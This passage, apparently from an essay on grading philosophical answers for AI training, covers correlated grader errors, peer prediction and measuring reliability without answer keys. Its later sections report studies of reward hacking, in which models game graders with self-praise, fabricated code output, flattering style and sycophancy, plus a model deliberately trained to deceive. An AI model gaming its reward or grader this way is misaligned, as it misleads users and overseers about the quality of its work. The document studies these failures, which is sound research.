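| Shared evidence | All the graders know the same objection | Preserves it, which does harm if the objection is misleading |
| Shared influence unrelated to merit | A fashionable style | Preserves the error |
| Influence on one grader | A bad night's sleep | Mostly removes the error |

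Correlated errors can make a large group less reliable than one person. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of the problems economists face are easy and half are hard. Each economist is right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on hard ones, for an average of 74%. The majority of a very large group is right on nearly every easy problem and wrong on nearly every hard one, so it is right only about 50% of the time. But accuracy falls slowly as the group grows. A majority of 101 economists would be right about 71% of the time, and it would take about 10,000 economists to bring this down to 51%.

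Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's theorem with a more modest one. It assumes that people face problems they tend to get right at least as often as problems they tend to get wrong to the same degree. For example, problems they get right 60% of the time must be at least as common as problems they get right 40% of the time. Larger groups then do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of problems that people get right more often than not. If philosophers' shared training made them more likely to be right than wrong on 80% of questions, a huge panel would be right on about 80% of them, and its majorities would be just as confident on the rest.

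Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, showed that deference to a leader doesn't always destroy independence. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and both are right 36% of the time, as expected if they were independent (0.6 × 0.6). In a comparable case without deference, each voter is right only 55% of the time, so following the leader makes them more accurate.

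But this example depends on an unusual balance. When the leader is wrong, the two voters are always both right or both wrong, and when the leader is right, they are both right less often than expected by chance. These patterns cancel out for one pair, but couldn't both hold for every pair in a group of five.

Ordinary deference is more harmful. Suppose a leader is right 80% of the time, and 1,001 graders each copy the leader on a random half of the questions and otherwise judge for themselves with 55% accuracy. Each grader's accuracy rises from 55% to 67.5%, but the majority now almost always sides with the leader, so its accuracy falls from over 99% to 80%. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) similarly argues that Condorcet's theorem can fail because a leader's opinions are reliable. A developer who let graders read a respected philosopher's verdict first could make each grader more accurate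 and the majority verdict less accurate.

### AI judges share mistakes too

A developer might add AI judges, language models that rate or compare answers in place of people, hoping to get more independent opinions. Researchers can measure how much these judges' errors overlap by testing them on questions with known answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. As judges, models overrated weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Philosophers may also overrate answers that repeat their own errors.

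Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

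People did better on this measure, with ten human answers counting as four to six independent ones. Kohli estimated this by drawing answers from the pool of 100 as if the people were interchangeable. Philosophers' answers might be less independent, because these people didn't share a profession and an education as philosophers do.

Models from different companies still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.66 to 0.97, within panels of models from the same family. It also finds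 that mixing families doesn't make errors independent if the judges all get the same prompt.

None of these experiments used philosophical questions. But models learn from what philosophers publish, so AI judges could share philosophers' fashions as well as each other's mistakes.

### Choosing and weighting graders

The most direct remedy is to hire philosophers from many schools of philosophy. In the earlier example, where taste accounts for 15% of the variation in scores, the average score of 100 graders who share one school's taste correlates with insight at 0.70. If each school has its own taste, unrelated to the others', using 20 graders from each of five schools raises the correlation to 0.90, because the schools' tastes partly cancel out. If half of the variation from taste is common to the whole profession, the correlation reaches only 0.78.

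Adding less accurate graders for variety may also make a panel worse, because their errors can outweigh the benefit of their independence. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On one test, though, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On another, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

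A developer with an unbalanced pool can give each school equal weight. Suppose 80 of the 100 graders come from one school and five from each of four others. In the version of the example where each school has its own taste, a simple average correlates with insight at 0.77, and weighting the schools equally raises the correlation to 0.86. This is still below the 0.90 for a balanced pool because the score now depends heavily on the random errors of the few graders from the small schools.

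The developer would still have to decide which school each grader belongs to. A reasonable start would be to look at where graders studied and what they believe about religion, given the evidence on what predicts philosophers' views. Grouping graders by how similar their scores are would be riskier, since careful graders may agree because they notice the same flaws. Giving them less weight would then discount their insight as well as their taste. Hossain and colleagues' method for discounting judges who make the same mistakes avoids this problem by using questions with trusted answers, which philosophy mostly lacks. Even with known answers, the gains may be small. The standard weighting methods that gave Kohli stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

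Another option is to keep the whole distribution of grades instead of only the average. An average of 50 could mean that every grader thought an essay was mediocre, or that half thought it was brilliant and half thought it was worthless. Recording the grades from each philosophical school separately would show whether graders split along school lines. But neither method would reveal a taste that every grader shares.

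A stricter rule is to trust a verdict only when rival camps agree on it. If moral realists and anti-realists both prefer the same essay on moral realism, their views on realism probably don't explain the preference. Opposite biases are especially useful because they can cancel out completely when the camps are the same size. In a related result for juries, Kaniovski (2008) proved that negative correlation between votes makes the majority more accurate and positive correlation makes it less accurate.

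Suppose each camp picks the better of two essays 70% of the time and their errors are independent. They will agree on 58% of the pairs, and about 84% of those shared judgments will be correct. The developer gets no verdict on the other 42%, which probably cover many of the most contested questions.

Rival camps may also share a bias, such as a liking for clever counterexamples. Suppose each camp is right on 70% of the pairs, but the shared bias makes both wrong on 20% of them, and their errors on the rest are independent. The camps then agree on about 83% of the pairs, compared with 58% if all their errors were independent. But when they agree, they are right only 74% of the time, compared with 84%.

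## Measuring graders' reliability without known answers

Shared errors limit how much a developer can gain by pooling philosophers' grades, but the grades alone don't show how large those errors are. Psychologists, statisticians and economists have found several ways to assess judges without an answer key. Most of these methods replace the missing answers with an assumption that may not hold in philosophy.

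### Asking the same grader twice

The simplest test is to have philosophers grade the same essays again a few months later. Suppose two philosophers' grades correlate at 0.30, while each philosopher's first and second grades correlate at 0.60. Then 30% of the variation is shared between graders, another 30% reflects each grader's own lasting opinions, and 40% is noise that changes from one reading to the next.

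Separating noise from lasting differences of opinion helps a developer choose a remedy. Clearer instructions or more time per essay might reduce the noise, but they would do less about lasting differences, which the developer can average out only by hiring more philosophers. The test also limits how closely a single grade can correlate with insight. That correlation can't exceed the square root of the retest correlation, which is about 0.77 here.

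The test works only if graders judge each essay afresh the second time. But philosophers may well remember a striking argument, and someone who remembers giving it 80 might give it 80 again just to be consistent. A longer gap between gradings makes them less likely to remember, but it also gives them more time to change their minds for good reasons, which the test counts as noise.

The choice of essays also matters because graders agree less when the items are close in quality, as with papers that survive desk rejection. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, urge caution about a study that found no agreement among reviewers of top-quality grant proposals. A developer should therefore test graders on essays that range from poor to excellent.

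Even a perfect retest result couldn't rule out shared error.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each of several doctors misclassifies patients when nobody knows the correct classifications. The idea is easiest to see with yes-or-no verdicts. Say that half of a set of essays deserve to pass, and that three graders judge them independently, each with the same chance p of being right. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each pair agrees on 82% of the essays, then

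p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82

and p is 0.9. If the graders differ in accuracy, the three pairs have three different agreement rates, which are enough to work out all three accuracies. With more graders, a computer starts from the majority verdicts, estimates each grader's error rate, gives accurate graders more weight, and repeats this until the estimates settle.

The equation has a second solution, p = 0.1, because graders who are wrong 90% of the time would agree as often as graders who are right 90% of the time. To choose 0.9, we have to assume that graders do better than chance. Smith says that on many questions we have no good reason to believe this about philosophers.

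The assumption of independent errors is even harder to defend. In a hypothetical set of essays, half are fashionable, and fashion is unrelated to merit. Three graders pass the fashionable essays and fail the others, apart from random slips 10% of the time. A fourth grader ignores fashion and gives the correct verdict 90% of the time.

| Grader | What the verdicts follow | Agreement with each of the fashion followers | Accuracy the method infers | Real accuracy |
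|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three | Fashion | 82% | 90% | 50% |
| The fourth | Merit | 50% | 50% | 90% |

If three graders follow fashion and a fourth follows merit, the method would count the fashionable verdicts as correct and give no weight to the only good grader. More verdicts wouldn't help, because the pattern would be identical if the three followed merit and the fourth followed fashion. Löwe, in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers*, similarly argues that applying Cohen's kappa to referees' verdicts can't show whether mathematics is a special case among fields.

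In *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review*, Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to the computational neuroscience conference where pairs of referees' scores correlated at only 0.16. Submissions had about nine reviews on average, and they treated the mean score from all of a submission's reviews as its true quality. They then gave more weight to referees whose scores for other submissions had been close to the mean. A referee whose errors were half as large as another's would get four times the weight. For scores based on only a few reviews, this weighting reduced the squared distance from the full mean by about 16%.

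That is useful for predicting what a whole community would say. But the model leaves out systematic bias, as Zahorodnii and colleagues acknowledge, so a philosopher who rightly resisted a fashion would lose influence. They also found that referees whose own submissions scored well were no closer to the average than other referees, so a developer shouldn't assume that successful authors make good graders.

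Anthropologists use a similar method, called cultural consensus theory, to infer a community's shared beliefs from how closely its members' answers agree. If an anthropologist wants to know which illnesses villagers consider contagious, the right answer is whatever the villagers generally believe. Among philosophers, the method would recover the profession's opinion. A later version allows for several groups with different shared answers, so it could separate moral realists from anti-realists, but a developer couldn't use it to determine which group was right.

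There may also be no single right grade, as Lee argued about journal papers. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note that developers usually check AI judges against one "gold label" merged from several people's ratings of an item, even when the item or the criteria are ambiguous. In such cases, methods that infer accuracy from agreement would count some reasonable interpretations as mistakes.

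### Answers that are more popular than expected

People who know something unusual often realize that most others don't know it. The "surprisingly popular" rule uses this. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer, and the rule picks the answer that gets more support than predicted.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outvoted. "No" therefore got more votes than predicted, so the rule correctly chose it.

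To see why this can work, suppose 90% of people would say yes if yes were correct, and 60% would say yes if no were correct. People who know both figures but not which answer is correct will predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If the correct answer is no, only 60% say yes, which is lower than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with known answers, such as whether a skin lesion was malignant, and it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It was particularly useful for pricing art. Professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they hesitated to call any one work expensive. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of them did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect cut the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

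Something similar could happen when philosophers grade an argument with a subtle mistake. Those who spot the mistake may expect most of their colleagues to miss it, while those who miss it have no reason to expect disagreement. The rule might also correct for a fashion that graders recognize. If 70% prefer the more stylish of two essays, but graders predicted that 85% would, the rule would select the plainer one. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (Lu and Kong, 2023) studies a similar problem, in which superficial features such as an author's identity or the length of a proof bias referees.

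Philosophers have already made the predictions needed to try the rule on their own views. In Bourget and Chalmers's *The Philosophical Metasurvey* (2009), philosophers estimated how colleagues at leading departments would answer each of the 30 questions in that year's PhilPapers Survey. The table uses the average estimates of 216 philosophers from those departments and leaves out "other" answers.

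| Answer | Predicted | Actual | More popular than predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is objective | 32.3% | 54.3% | Yes |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% | No |
| The mind is physical | 72.4% | 67.6% | No |
| The mind is not physical | 27.6% | 32.4% | Yes |

On aesthetic value, the rule picks the majority view, although philosophers had expected the opposite view to be more common. On the mind, it picks the minority view, which is outnumbered two to one.

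Neither result is good evidence about beauty or the mind. The rule assumes that more people accept an answer when it is true than when it is false, and that they know roughly how many would accept it in each case. Nobody knows what share of philosophers would think the mind is physical if it were not. If the share would be about the same either way, the gap between 72.4% and 67.6% shows only that philosophers misjudged their colleagues.

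Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers often misjudged their colleagues' views. The typical estimate was wrong by about 15 percentage points. Younger philosophers tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.29 with year of birth), and some older ones may have relied on an outdated impression of the profession. On 16 questions, philosophers expected the right majority but underestimated its size. There, the rule of choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted automatically agrees with the majority, even if the underestimate arose only because unsure people guess numbers close to 50%. On Newcomb's problem, the rule favors taking one box because of a gap of only 0.4 points between actual and predicted support, which could easily be due to chance.

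The people who made predictions may also have been unusual, since they were only about 23% of the survey's respondents, according to Bourget and Chalmers's *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*.

Repeating the exercise today would be difficult. PhilPapers did not plan a Metasurvey for 2020 because the results of the first survey were already well known. Philosophers who know how their colleagues voted can predict the results without thinking about the questions. This would be less of a problem for a developer using new essays, since nobody has published votes on them.

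Even if all its assumptions hold, the rule only picks the best answer given the evidence people have. Prelec and colleagues accept that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

The rule grew out of an earlier payment scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. With the averages above, a philosopher would earn ln(54.3 / 32.3) ≈ 0.52 for saying that aesthetic value is objective and lose about 0.39 for saying that it is subjective. Nobody knows these figures in advance, and under the scheme's assumptions people do best on average by answering honestly, though honest answers can still be wrong. The incentive to answer honestly matters if a developer pays bonuses, because a bonus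 for agreeing with other graders would encourage philosophers to give conventional grades.

### Peer prediction for language models

The truth serum is a type of peer prediction, which scores people's answers by how they relate to other people's. Researchers have begun to use such methods to train and test language models. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen's version, described in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one model answers a question, and a second model uses that answer to predict what a third model will say. The first answer scores well if it improves the prediction. For example, if the second model gives the third model's actual answer a probability of 25% before seeing the first answer and 50% after, the first answer's score is ln(0.50 / 0.25) ≈ 0.69.

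The idea is that informed people can often predict where others will make mistakes on a tricky problem, but uninformed people can't predict what experts will say.

Qiu and colleagues first trained a model to give deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. Training it to give answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller. In other tests, ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive answers from models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

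The method's impressive results came from correcting answers that the researchers had deliberately made deceptive. The same training changed ordinary models little. Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is a good strategy for each model if the others are honest and all of them start with the same expectations about how answers are related. They relaxed the second condition by using large, varied groups of models. They didn't prove that honest answers are true, and their theorems don't cover models that coordinate their answers. Fashion could have the same effect as coordination, because if everyone favors fashionable theses, one fashionable answer helps predict the next and both score well.

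The same problem would affect a measure that Schoenebeck and Kong (2024) helped develop for subjective tasks such as academic peer review. It scores a model's judgments by how much information they share with reference judgments, which don't have to be correct. If philosophers wrote the reference judgments, the model could score well by learning their tastes as well as their insights.

The surprisingly popular rule has had mixed results with language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives a theoretical case in which majority voting is right 7/8 of the time, the rule is right only 3/4 of the time, and a modified version of the rule is always right. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) adapts the rule to combine marks from three models, but treats the results as exploratory because the original rule was designed for large panels.

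### Planting mistakes

Researchers can measure reliability more directly by planting mistakes, which gives them some known answers, as in the proposed experiment with matched arguments. The mistakes can be fallacies or misquotations, such as a line that reverses what Hume wrote. Medical researchers have tested journal referees with planted mistakes.

The test also needs essays without planted mistakes, because a grader who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose one philosopher flags 14 of 20 flawed essays and 4 of 20 sound ones, while another flags 18 flawed essays and 14 sound ones. The second catches more mistakes but is much worse at telling flawed essays from sound ones. The first flags flawed essays at a rate 50 percentage points higher than sound ones, and the second at a rate only 20 points higher. If Chappell is right about overcritical referees, some philosophers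 will look like the second grader. Graders should also have to say what the mistake is, so they don't get credit for a lucky guess.

Comparing how often graders catch the same fallacy in fashionable and unfashionable essays can reveal a bias they share. Comparing arguments for opposite conclusions can also reveal one.

Testing graders with planted mistakes assumes that those mistakes resemble natural ones. This is reasonable for fallacies and misquotations but less so for disputed premises, since researchers can't plant the premise that the mind is physical and count every grader who accepts it as having missed a mistake.

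For natural mistakes, researchers can borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one philosopher finds 12 mistakes in a set of essays, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second philosopher found half of the first one's mistakes. If the second also found half of all the mistakes, there are about 20. Together the two philosophers found 16, so they missed about 4. But this assumes that each mistake is equally easy to find and that the philosophers search independently. The estimate also leaves out any mistakes that their training has taught both philosophers to overlook.

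### Testing graders on questions with answers

Developers can also test philosophers on related questions that have known answers. In logic, they could verify an unpublished theorem with a proof checker, then ask philosophers whether it is true. In formal decision theory, they could ask whether someone with certain preferences would accept a series of trades that is sure to lose money. They could also ask whether Kant made a particular claim in a particular book.

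It is hard to generalize from these questions to ones without known answers. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argued that philosophers can't calibrate their intuitions the way scientists calibrate an instrument. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, people could check that his telescope wasn't creating them by pointing it at distant objects on Earth and then going to look. To check an intuition about knowledge or fairness, we would need another way to find out what knowledge or fairness is, which we could then use instead of the intuition. Without one, we can't tell whether the intuition reveals something real or is an artifact of how our minds work.

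Scientists also use theories to decide which observations to trust, and observations to decide which theories to trust. But Cummins points out that successful predictions give scientists independent evidence that a theory is right. Irikefe writes in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* that Weinberg and his colleagues, as well as Avner Baz, have raised the same challenge and concluded that philosophers lack much of the knowledge they claim to get from thinking about cases.

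A common reply is that the objection about independent calibration would also apply to perception. We can check one person's eyesight against another's, or against touch, but we can't check perception as a whole without relying on perception. If that doesn't make perception useless, a lack of independent calibration shouldn't by itself make intuition useless. However, we can check our senses against one another in detail, and people from different backgrounds generally agree about where a table is. Intuitions about contested cases have much less support of this kind.

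Others defend reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that carefully considered moral judgments deserve some initial trust, and that comparing them with background theories and other people's beliefs can remove bias. This comparison could correct one philosopher's prejudice, but it would be less effective against a prejudice that the other people and their theories share.

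Cummins's argument may also make independent access sound too much like all or nothing, since people sometimes gain it only after they have made a judgment. In the 1890s, for example, the logician Gottlob Frege built a system on a principle implying that every condition picks out a set of things that meet it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that this leads to a contradiction. Philosophers could collect intuitions that were later proved or refuted and count how many were right, although settled questions might be easier than those still open.

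Testing can help a developer choose between graders without certifying intuition in general. But Cummins's objection applies again to how much it helps. The top 10% of graders on a test are typically about 1.75 standard deviations above average. If skill on the test correlated at 0.3 with skill at judging open philosophical questions, those graders would be about 0.5 standard deviations above average on the open questions. If the correlation were zero, selecting them would achieve nothing, and nobody can measure the correlation directly without answers to the open questions. Proposals to choose AI reasoning methods by their success on checkable questions run the same risk that this success won't carry over to open ones.

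The developer could at least check whether skill transfers between subjects with known answers. If philosophers who do well in logic also do well at interpreting texts, that is some reason to expect their skill to extend to questions without known answers. If it doesn't transfer even that far, a good score in logic is weak evidence of how well someone will grade an essay on free will.

### How finely graders distinguish

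Some graders give nearly every essay a 7 out of 10. They may be very consistent, but their grades do little to show a developer which essays are better. *Refinement* (Grant, Meilă and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of how finely a grader distinguishes between items. It doesn't require correct answers or even a second grader.

Refinement is the entropy of a grader's original scores minus their entropy after rounding to whole numbers. Entropy is higher when scores are more varied and so harder to predict. If p is the share of items that get a particular score, entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all the scores used. A grader who gives four essays 2.8, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.2 has an entropy of ln(4) ≈ 1.39. All four scores round to 3, which reduces the entropy to zero, so the refinement is 1.39. A grader who gives all four essays 3.0 has a refinement of zero.

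Grant and colleagues applied this to 216 grant proposal reviews by 26 reviewers. Reviewers strongly preferred whole numbers, but less so for the overall score than for specific criteria such as innovation. Only the overall score affected funding, so reviewers may have taken more care with it.

This method assumes nothing about truth, so philosophy easily meets its assumptions. For the same reason, the method can't show that a grader is any good, and a grader who chose decimals at random would also score highly. Grant and colleagues stress that the method measures information, not accuracy.

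The measure is more useful alongside others. Grant and colleagues suggest that graders who make fine distinctions but disagree may be applying different perspectives. Having them grade the same work again could test this, since each grader's scores should stay similar if they reflect a perspective, whereas random decimals would change. Agreement between graders who make only coarse distinctions may partly come from the scale, because rounding can turn a small disagreement into a match.

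### A combined protocol

A developer could combine these methods in a trial with, say, 60 philosophers from several schools of thought:

1. Before grading, the philosophers answer checkable questions about logic, decision theory and philosophical texts. They also report where they trained and what they think about the topics of the essays.
2. Each philosopher grades 50 essays of mixed quality. Twenty of the essays exist in two versions, one with a planted mistake. Each philosopher sees ten flawed versions and ten sound ones, and never both versions of the same essay.
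3. For every essay, the philosopher identifies any serious mistake, gives a grade and predicts the average grade from the others.
4. Three months later, the philosopher grades ten of the essays again, mixed in with new ones.
5. When the predictions favor a different verdict from the majority's, philosophers from rival schools discuss the essay and look for a mistake that most graders missed.

The developer could then give less weight to graders who contradict themselves, miss planted mistakes or flag sound essays as flawed. It shouldn't give graders less weight just because their grades are far from the average, since they may be the only ones avoiding an error the others share.

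With 600 readings of flawed essays, the trial would measure the pool's overall detection rate to within a few percentage points. It would measure each individual's rate much less precisely, because a philosopher who typically catches 70% of mistakes could easily catch five or nine out of ten.

The trial would show little about whether philosophers recognize original insights, because researchers can plant fallacies for graders to find but can't plant original insights. It also wouldn't detect a false premise that every grader finds obvious. A panel of Descartes's followers, all convinced that matter is just extension in space, could have graded consistently, spotted fallacies and known their texts, but they would still have overrated arguments based on that premise. They would also have expected their colleagues to grade those arguments as highly, so their predictions would have revealed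 nothing unusual.

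## What models learn from noisy and biased graders

Developers can't remove all of their graders' errors, so they need to know how much harm the rest would do. Machine-learning researchers have studied this mostly with arithmetic and programming tasks, where they know the right answers and can corrupt the scores on purpose. Random errors usually slow training or lower accuracy by a few points. Errors that raise the scores of answers with a recognizable feature can do far more harm, because a model can learn to produce that feature.

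### Scores corrupted at random

Suppose an automatic checker gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but reverses a random 20% of its verdicts. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, but training still pushes the model toward right answers. In general,

gap = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

The gap reaches zero when the checker reverses half of its verdicts. Beyond that point, training favors wrong answers.

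*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and found that experiments with random errors broadly fit this pattern. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But some models are more fragile, and one collapsed when researchers reversed only 30% of the rewards.

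Accepting bad answers does more harm than rejecting good ones. In the programming experiments of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model trained with a perfect checker solved 20.8% of problems on the first attempt. With the gap reduced to 0.3, it solved 16.0% when the checker erred mostly by rejecting good programs and 14.6% when it erred mostly by accepting bad ones. If philosophers are as overcritical as Chappell suspects, they at least tend toward the less harmful mistake.

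In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on 374 programming problems. It scored 89.0 out of 100 after training with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards for all of the model's answers to a randomly chosen 20% of problems, it lost less than a point, and at 30% it lost about two. With only 90 test problems and a few runs, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. Reversing the rewards for scattered individual answers seemed to do more damage than reversing them for whole problems. At a rate of 10%, the first lowered the model's best score by about four points and the second by one.

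Graders who compare answers make most of their mistakes on close calls. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated this by using a large reward model in place of human graders to choose the better answer in each of up to 300,000 pairs. Adding noise changed 33.6% of its choices. Smaller reward models trained on the noisy choices still improved with more data in nearly the same way as those trained on choices without noise, but the improvement was slow. In theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 40%.

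Low agreement among philosophers would therefore not rule them out as graders if their disagreements were random. It would be worse if they made mistakes that the model is already inclined to make. Other researchers had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this claim and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in the earlier data were right. After removing those, they trained a model on an answer key made up entirely of its own past mistakes, and its accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than with a correct key. The model earned more reward from the faulty key because that key matched what the model already tended to say.

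Ordinary human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for a database task and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the uncorrected versions were 5 to 12% less accurate. Philosophers' shared mistakes could work like the faulty answer key if the model has already learned them from philosophers' writing.

### Errors that a model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random checker errors with errors tied to a feature of the answer. They trained models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly delayed training. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word, even if the sum was wrong. One model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker, but stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

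The models opened their answers with "Certainly" and then mostly reasoned correctly, but with "python" they wrote imitation computer code and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues then tried many short phrases and found that the damage depended mainly on how often the model already used a phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Performance collapsed when they rewarded a common phrase that went with worse answers. If the common phrase went with better answers, performance stalled, because once every answer contained the phrase, every answer received full reward and the reward could no longer improve the model.

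The number of mistakes a checker made at the start of training poorly predicted the outcome. A checker that accepted answers somewhat too high or too low made more mistakes than one that accepted such errors in only one direction, but it did less harm. This somewhat supports hiring graders with opposite biases.

Wrongly penalizing a feature was also less harmful than wrongly rewarding one. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to do the math in Chinese. Similarly, if graders disliked plain prose, a model might learn to present the same good arguments in a more fashionable style, which would do little harm.

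Some consistent errors barely matter because the model can't take advantage of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that programming tests that accept some wrong programs raised the model's training score by about 8 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems.

Essays are more like the open-ended tasks in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), where an AI judge scores answers against a rubric. The researchers added a bonus for a feature of the answer, which was either certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular format or praise for the answer itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On a test of health questions, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

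The model took between 68 and 116 training steps to exploit the bonuses for words and blessings, which were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took over 450 steps to exploit the bonus for it.

### Length, confidence and flattery

Reward models also learn biases that nobody introduced deliberately. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes tests for several, including preferences for longer answers, assertive language and agreement with the user.

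Sycophancy, the bias toward agreeing with the user, is the easiest to measure. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. When a reward model had favored the right answer and a user then suggested a wrong one, it switched to the user's answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the reward model and the test.

Written principles don't necessarily prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports on a reward model fitted to preferences that were supposed to follow Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers responded by forbidding positive weights for undesirable behavior. A developer could do the same for fashionable vocabulary, but only for biases it had listed. Biases can also be linked. *Reward Bias Substitution*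 (2026) describes research in which a model that learned to exploit a preference for length also became more sycophantic, and one that learned to exploit a preference for sycophancy also gave longer answers.

Creative writing, like philosophy, has no answer key, and models trained on it have learned to make their work look good to graders. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained with an ordinary reward model added justifications and praise of its own work. These additions were about seven times as long as those from a model trained with a method designed to prevent this. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), after only ten steps, the training system added a penalty for dialogue that created "the illusion of depth without coherent meaning". This fault may be harder to spot in philosophy than in fiction, because a difficult philosophical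 passage can be worth the effort. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that stories from models trained against AI judges became more alike in style.

### The best of 100 answers

Selecting answers by score can produce more taste than insight, even if graders reward the two equally. In the pooled score from the earlier example, half of the variation comes from insight and half from a taste that all the graders share. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Assume again that insight and taste are independent, and also that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

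The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning answer's score is therefore about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its insight isn't, because insight is only part of the score. The expected gain in insight is 2.5 times the correlation between insight and the score:

gain in insight = 2.5 × spread of insight / √(spread of insight² + spread of taste²)

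With equal spreads, this is 2.5 / √2 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations, and taste rises by the same amount.

If the model's answers instead vary twice as much in taste as in insight, the gain in insight falls to 2.5 / √5 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations, while the gain in taste is 2.5 × 2 / √5 ≈ 2.2. A standard deviation of taste is now worth twice as many points as one of insight, so taste contributes about four times as much to the winner's lead over the average answer. The graders' standards haven't changed, but the winner is mostly the answer that best suits their taste, because that is where the answers differ most.

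This could easily happen, because a model can change its style with less effort than it takes to find a better argument. A developer would not predict it from testing graders on human-written essays in which insight and taste varied equally.

The table also shows what happens if insight and taste are correlated.

| Spread of taste compared with insight | Correlation between them | Gain in insight | Gain in taste |
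|---|---|---|---|
| No taste in the score | – | 2.5 | – |
| Equal | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Double | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Double | +0.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Double | −0.5 | 0 | 2.2 |

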